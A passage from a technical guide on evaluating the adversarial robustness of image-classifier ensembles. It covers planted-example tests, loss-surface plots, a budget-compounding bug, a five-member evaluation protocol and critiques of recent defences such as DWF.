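3. Train a new last layer with two classes, one for the corner image and one for everything else. Skip the image if the new layer can't separate them perfectly.
4. Move the new decision boundary very close to the corner image, so that random changes seldom cross it.
5. Run the original attack, with its original settings, on the new classifier.
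6. For comparison, try 400 random changes within the budget.

The corner image is an adversarial example by construction, so an attack that finds none has failed. To pass, the attack has to succeed on at least 95% of images and do much better than random search. If random search does nearly as well, the test is too easy to be informative.

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of 13 published defences, and 11 of the evaluations failed. The attack with the batch normalisation bug found an adversarial example for only 4% of images. EMPIR's evaluation passed despite its bug because the modified classifier classifies every original image correctly, so its predicted labels match the true ones. The other faulty evaluation that passed had an easy test, in which random search succeeded on more than 75% of images.

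Four of the stronger attacks that later broke these defences also failed the test. An attack that fails can therefore still be useful, but there may be more adversarial examples to find.

*Gradient Masking All-at-Once* applied the test to the original evaluation of Ensemble Everything Everywhere, which passed on 60% of images. On the other 40%, the attack missed a planted adversarial example. This showed, without a new attack, that the reported robust accuracy was unreliable. It doesn't give a corrected figure, since the real ensemble's adversarial examples may be easier or harder to find than the planted ones.

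An ensemble needs a new last layer for each member. Zimmermann and colleagues did something similar for the error-correcting-code ensemble, training a set of two-class outputs to replace the originals. They also rescale the new logits to the range of the old ones, because very large logits can make an attack fail. The modified ensemble should keep the original combining rule, since that rule may be what hides the gradient.

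The test is probably too easy for ensembles whose members' gradients cancel. All the new last layers learn the same distinction, so the members' gradients are likely to point in more similar directions than before. For a five-member vote, the evaluator could make the test harder by training only three members to misclassify the corner image.

### Plotting the loss surface

A plot of the loss around one image can suggest why an attack is failing. The evaluator picks a direction $d_1$ from the image $x$ to a known adversarial example and a random direction $d_2$ perpendicular to $d_1$, then plots the loss at $x+a\,d_1+b\,d_2$ for a grid of values of $a$ and $b$. If no adversarial example within the budget is known, the evaluator can use one found with a larger budget.

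*Gradient Masking All-at-Once* plotted the loss surface for Ensemble Everything Everywhere in three ways. With fresh noise on every query, the surface was full of tall spikes. With the noise fixed, it was much smoother but still had a marked local minimum. Averaging the loss over many draws of the noise gave a fairly smooth surface with small spikes. The randomness therefore caused most of the roughness, which suggests averaging gradients over draws.

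For a deterministic ensemble, plotting each member's loss separately also helps. If every member's loss is steep but the ensemble's is flat, the members' gradients are probably cancelling out, and an attack that reweights the members is worth trying. If the members' losses are flat too, the evaluator should look for saturated outputs. A smooth plot is only weak reassurance because it shows two directions in a 3,072-dimensional input space.

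### Loss curves and steps to failure

The loss at each step of PGD is easy to record, and a smooth curve that levels off looks like evidence of a sound attack. In 2026, Durgule studied whether such curves can distinguish robust models from weaker ones. Durgule trained the same small network in three ways on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. For each model, Durgule recorded a single PGD run of 20 steps of ε/4 on each of 3,000 correctly classified images. A separate test with three restarts measured robust accuracy.

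| Training | Unaltered images | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training at ε = 0.1 | 86.0% | 73.0% | 8.4% |
| Adversarial training at ε = 0.2 | 84.4% | 75.3% | 68.2% |

The two adversarially trained models had similar loss curves, with average final losses of 0.388 and 0.440, although their robust accuracies at ε = 0.2 were 60 points apart. Durgule concludes that the shape of the curves doesn't measure robustness, and that the step at which a model first misclassifies each image distinguishes the models better.

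The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds, because the loss curves come from attacks at ε = 0.1, where the two models' accuracies are only 2.3 points apart and similar curves would be expected. The study also describes the gradients as behaving similarly, but its measurements differ a lot between the models. The cosine between successive gradients at the first step averaged 0.76 for the model trained at ε = 0.1 and 0.20 for the more robust model, which was trained at ε = 0.2.

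The number of attack steps before failure clearly separated the ordinary model, which mostly failed at the first step, from the other two models. It can't have differed much between those two, since the attack with restarts left about 85% and 89% of their initially correct images correctly classified at ε = 0.1. The study also covers only one network with two convolutional layers, one dataset and no ensembles.

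Recording the step at which each image is first misclassified is still worthwhile, because it needs no extra model evaluations if the attack already checks the label at every step. If new misclassifications are still appearing near the end of a run, the run was too short. If they stopped early, more steps with the same settings will probably find few others.

### When the attack breaks the rules

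A bug can also make an attack look too strong. The first version of *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, from November 2024, reported that Ensemble Everything Everywhere had 4% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 1% on CIFAR-100. The corrected figures were 11% and 14%.

The PGD function was correct and kept every pixel within 8 grey levels of its value in the input image. But the attack ran this function for up to 20 rounds, and each round after the first measured that limit from the previous round's output instead of the original photograph. A pixel value of 100 could rise to 108 in the first round, 116 in the second and 124 in the third. When Fort reran the code, the largest changes after the first four rounds were 8, 15.8, 23.6 and 30.5 grey levels. Twenty rounds could in principle produce a change of 160, and one published example had a change of 83, which is plainly visible.

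Fort found the bug in December 2024, after writing a separate version of the attack that tracked the size of the changes and did not reproduce the results. The attackers confirmed it within days. The defence was still far less robust than its designers had reported, but the attackers' figure for robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 had been about 13 points too low.

The remedy is to save the altered images and check them with a standalone script that shares no code with the attack. For each image, the script should:

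- load the original and its true label from the dataset, not from the attack's output;
- confirm that no pixel value differs from the original by more than ε, with an allowance of about one millionth for rounding;
- confirm that every value is between 0 and 1;
- load the ensemble's saved weights, freeze its batch normalisation layers and classify the image with the real combining rule;
- count a success only if all of these checks pass and the label is wrong.

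Saving an image as a PNG rounds each value to a whole grey level. This is harmless at a budget of 8/255, but ε = 0.01 is 2.55 grey levels, and a change of that size would round up to 3 and exceed the limit. JPEG compression alters the pixels unpredictably. Saving the images as floating-point arrays avoids both problems.

### A protocol for five members

The following protocol is for an ensemble of five ResNet-20 networks that averages logits, tested on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

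1. Before attacking, fix the weights, the combining rule, the budget and a random set of 1,000 test images. Record the accuracy on the unaltered images.
2. Train five ordinary ResNet-20 networks as a control, and confirm that the attack reduces their combined accuracy almost to zero.
3. Check ten images for zero gradients and unstable losses.
4. Run PGD on the average logits with the margin loss, using 100 steps of 2/255 from each of five random starts. Check the ensemble's label after every step.
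5. On the images that survive, run 200 steps from one new start. If accuracy falls by more than about half a point, keep doubling.
6. On the remaining images, run 100 steps towards each of the nine wrong classes, then attack each member separately with the settings from step 4.
7. Run AutoAttack, which includes a gradient-free attack, and MORA.
8. Apply the test with planted adversarial examples to 100 images, using the attack from step 4.
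9. Save the successful images and check them with the standalone script.
10. Repeat the attack at 0.01, 4/255 and 16/255, and confirm that accuracy reaches chance level at a very large budget.

If the ensemble averages probabilities or takes a vote, step 4 should also attack the averaged probabilities or a softened vote. The label check should use the ensemble's actual decision rule.

The main attack requires at most 1,000 images × 5 members × 100 steps × 5 restarts, or 2.5 million member gradient computations. If 400 images survive it, the longer run adds up to 0.4 million, the targeted runs 1.8 million and the attacks on single members 1 million. These follow-up attacks total up to 3.2 million, only 0.7 million more than the main attack, because they skip the images it has already broken.

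With 1,000 images, the sampling error is about 3 percentage points either way when accuracy is near 40%. Comparing two ensembles on the same images reduces the sampling error in the difference between their accuracies. Accuracy can vary between training runs by more than the sampling error, as the results for GAL suggest, so a claim about a training method should be based on several separately trained ensembles.

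The table shows what to report. The results in it are invented.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Ensemble | 5 ResNet-20 members, averaging logits, 3 training runs |
| Images | 1,000 random CIFAR-10 test images, list published |
| Budget | ℓ∞, 8/255, pixel values from 0 to 1 |
| Main attack | PGD on the average logits, margin loss |
| Steps, step size, restarts | 100, 2/255, 5 |
| Image kept | First one with a wrong label |
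| Accuracy on unaltered images | 88.0% |
| Robust accuracy after the main attack | 40.0% |
| After 200 steps | 39.7% |
| After targeted and single-member attacks | 37.9% |
| After AutoAttack and MORA | 37.1% |
| Undefended control, main attack | 0.2% |
| Planted examples found | 98 of 100, compared with 9 by random search |
| Largest change in the saved images | 8/255 |
| Code, weights and altered images | Public link |

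The robust accuracy in each row counts an image as correct only if every attack up to that row failed on it. This shows which attack lowered the accuracy and whether the last few were still finding new adversarial examples. Carlini and colleagues also ask for a script that classifies an image with the full defence in one command. Checking a result without working code can be slow. They mention one project that spent five times longer rebuilding defences than attacking them.

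### Three recent defences

Recent papers on ensembles sometimes fail even the checks that take little compute. In the 2026 evaluation of E-SMAD, BIM and PGD gave very different results, and both attacks ran for too few steps. Before comparing E-SMAD with other defences, an evaluator should run both attacks for more steps and score each image by its worst result. The evaluator should also add a test at a perturbation budget of 8/255, since the original budget was 0.1.

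CEAR, also from 2026, has a different problem because it was tested by attacking one member at a time. The protocol's main attack would instead compute gradients through the combined prediction and average each one over several draws of the ensemble's noise.

The evaluation in *Divided We Fall* (Meymani and Razavi-Far, 2025) looks much better at first. Its defence, DWF, combines nine ResNet-18 networks. One is first trained on ordinary images, four on FGSM examples and four on PGD examples. A small extra network sets the weight of each member's logits for each image, and all ten networks are then trained together. PGD attacks the whole system, including the weighting network, with a perturbation limit of 8/255 and steps of 2/255. Accuracy falls only from 65.5% after 10 steps to 64.2% after 100 steps with three restarts, averaged over five training runs.

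The control fails, however. Under the 100-step attack, eight undefended CIFAR-10 networks kept between 37% and 46% accuracy, when they should have been close to zero. The comparison with FGSM fails as well:

| CIFAR-10 model | FGSM, ε = 0.03 | PGD, 8/255, 100 steps, 3 restarts |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ordinary training | 41.0% | 37.1% |
| ResNet-18 trained on FGSM examples | 48.4% | 58.0% |
| ResNet-18 trained on PGD examples | 41.5% | 58.1% |
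| ADVMoE, an earlier defence | 40.9% | 42.5% |
| SoE, an earlier defence | 60.3% | 62.0% |
| DWF | 74.8% | 64.2% |

On four of the five defended models, one step of FGSM lowered accuracy more than 100 steps of PGD did, even though PGD had a slightly larger budget. For the classifier trained on PGD examples, the gap was almost 17 points. Another odd result was on SVHN, where ADVMoE's accuracy fell by less than 5 points between 10 and 50 steps, then dropped from 42.7% at 50 steps to 8.3% at 100.

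Meymani and Razavi-Far argue that DWF doesn't mask its gradients, because its accuracy falls as the attack gets stronger and its predictions aren't random, but neither point rules out masking. The ADP ensemble's accuracy also fell as ε grew, and a deterministic ensemble can still have useless gradients. They ran no gradient-free attack, and their "adaptive" attack averages the gradient over one draw, which is ordinary PGD on a deterministic model.

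The results alone aren't enough to identify the bug, but the scale of the pixel values would be a good place to look. Before an image enters these networks, the code subtracts an average from each colour value and divides by a standard deviation of about 0.2. If the PGD code applied its budget after that division, a limit of 8 grey levels would shrink to about 1.6. If the FGSM code applied its budget before the division, the difference would explain both why the control networks survived and why FGSM did better than PGD.

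DWF may still be more robust than the other models, since it did best under both attacks. But its lead over SoE is 2 points under PGD and 14 under FGSM, and an attack that can't break an undefended network doesn't show which of the two is more robust. A new evaluation should start with the ordinary ResNet-18 and move on to DWF only after PGD has reduced that network's accuracy to nearly 0%. It could then attack a plain average of the nine members' logits and test the resulting images on the full DWF system, in case the weighting network is masking the gradient.
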